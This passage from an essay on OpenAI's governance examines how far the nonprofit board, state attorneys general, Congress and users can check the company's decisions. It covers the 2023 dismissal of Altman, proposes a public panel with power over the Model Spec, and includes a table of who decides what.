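OpenAI can reply that other people can already act for the public. The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) argued in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that such powers were necessary but far from sufficient. They were writing in June 2025, while OpenAI was still negotiating its new structure. Delaware law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to put profit ahead of its public purpose, even if a nonprofit chose them. The two lawyers also feared that state attorneys general would be left supervising a nonprofit too weak to act. Both had signed the open letter against the restructuring.

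OpenAI's final agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that October met part of this objection. The directors of the business must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and a committee of the nonprofit can order OpenAI to halt a model's release. The mission-only rule usually doesn't cover decisions about prices, ads or retiring a popular model, so the directors can also consider profit when making them.

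The nonprofit's board has tried to use its power over management once. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode suggests that a board's legal authority gives it much less power when the staff and investors it depends on oppose it. Users had no part in the dispute, and they don't elect the directors.

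In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve tensions in favor of their financial interests. This is plausible as a general tendency but too sweeping as a rule, since OpenAI gave up sales when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and slowed its own research when it paused training.

Elected governments have the clearest right to overrule the company, because they can make laws that bind it and voters can remove them. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asks Congress to increase federal oversight by requiring the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models and help create a system of independent assessors. OpenAI already submits to some testing by the American and British governments under voluntary agreements.

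OpenAI also wants the federal law, once it is comprehensive, to override state laws on the same dangers. Until then, OpenAI supports several state laws. A single national standard would be simpler to follow, but Californians couldn't set stricter rules on those dangers than Congress did. The Decoder asks how democratic control is supposed to work while AI labs spend millions on politics through Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Most ChatGPT users live outside the United States, so they can't vote for the officials with the most power over OpenAI.

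#### The promise of April 2026

Altman wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. More than seven months later, people outside OpenAI have much more influence over some decisions than over others.

| Decision | Who decides | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of one's own chats | The user, within OpenAI's rules | Decide |
| How ChatGPT should behave | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Advise |
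| Prices, usage limits and ads | OpenAI | Complain or leave |
| When to retire a model | OpenAI | Complain or leave |
| When to release a powerful model | OpenAI, with a nonprofit committee able to stop it and the White House involved | Vote for a government |
| Whether to build stronger models | OpenAI | Vote for a government |

Altman's promise is closest to being true for the release of powerful models, where officials and the nonprofit both have some influence. But talks between a company and the White House fall far short of the democratic process on "egalitarian principles" that he also called for. On the other key decisions, the public can at most advise OpenAI, stop using its products or hope for a new law. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that people, institutions and societies should shape the future along with AI companies, but didn't say which of OpenAI's decisions they would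 hand over.

OpenAI could bind itself on some of these without waiting for a government. It could guarantee six months' notice before it retires a model. It could also convene a randomly chosen panel that sets its own agenda, and agree to adopt any change to the Model Spec that two-thirds of the panel supports unless the nonprofit's safety committee objects. The committee could then veto changes in cases such as personalized political messages, but the company would no longer have the final say on everything else.

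A panel that set its own agenda could also discuss more than ChatGPT's behavior. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that democratic processes might one day cover the economic effects of AI and the distribution of its benefits, but the grants, the survey and the dataset all concerned how a model should answer.
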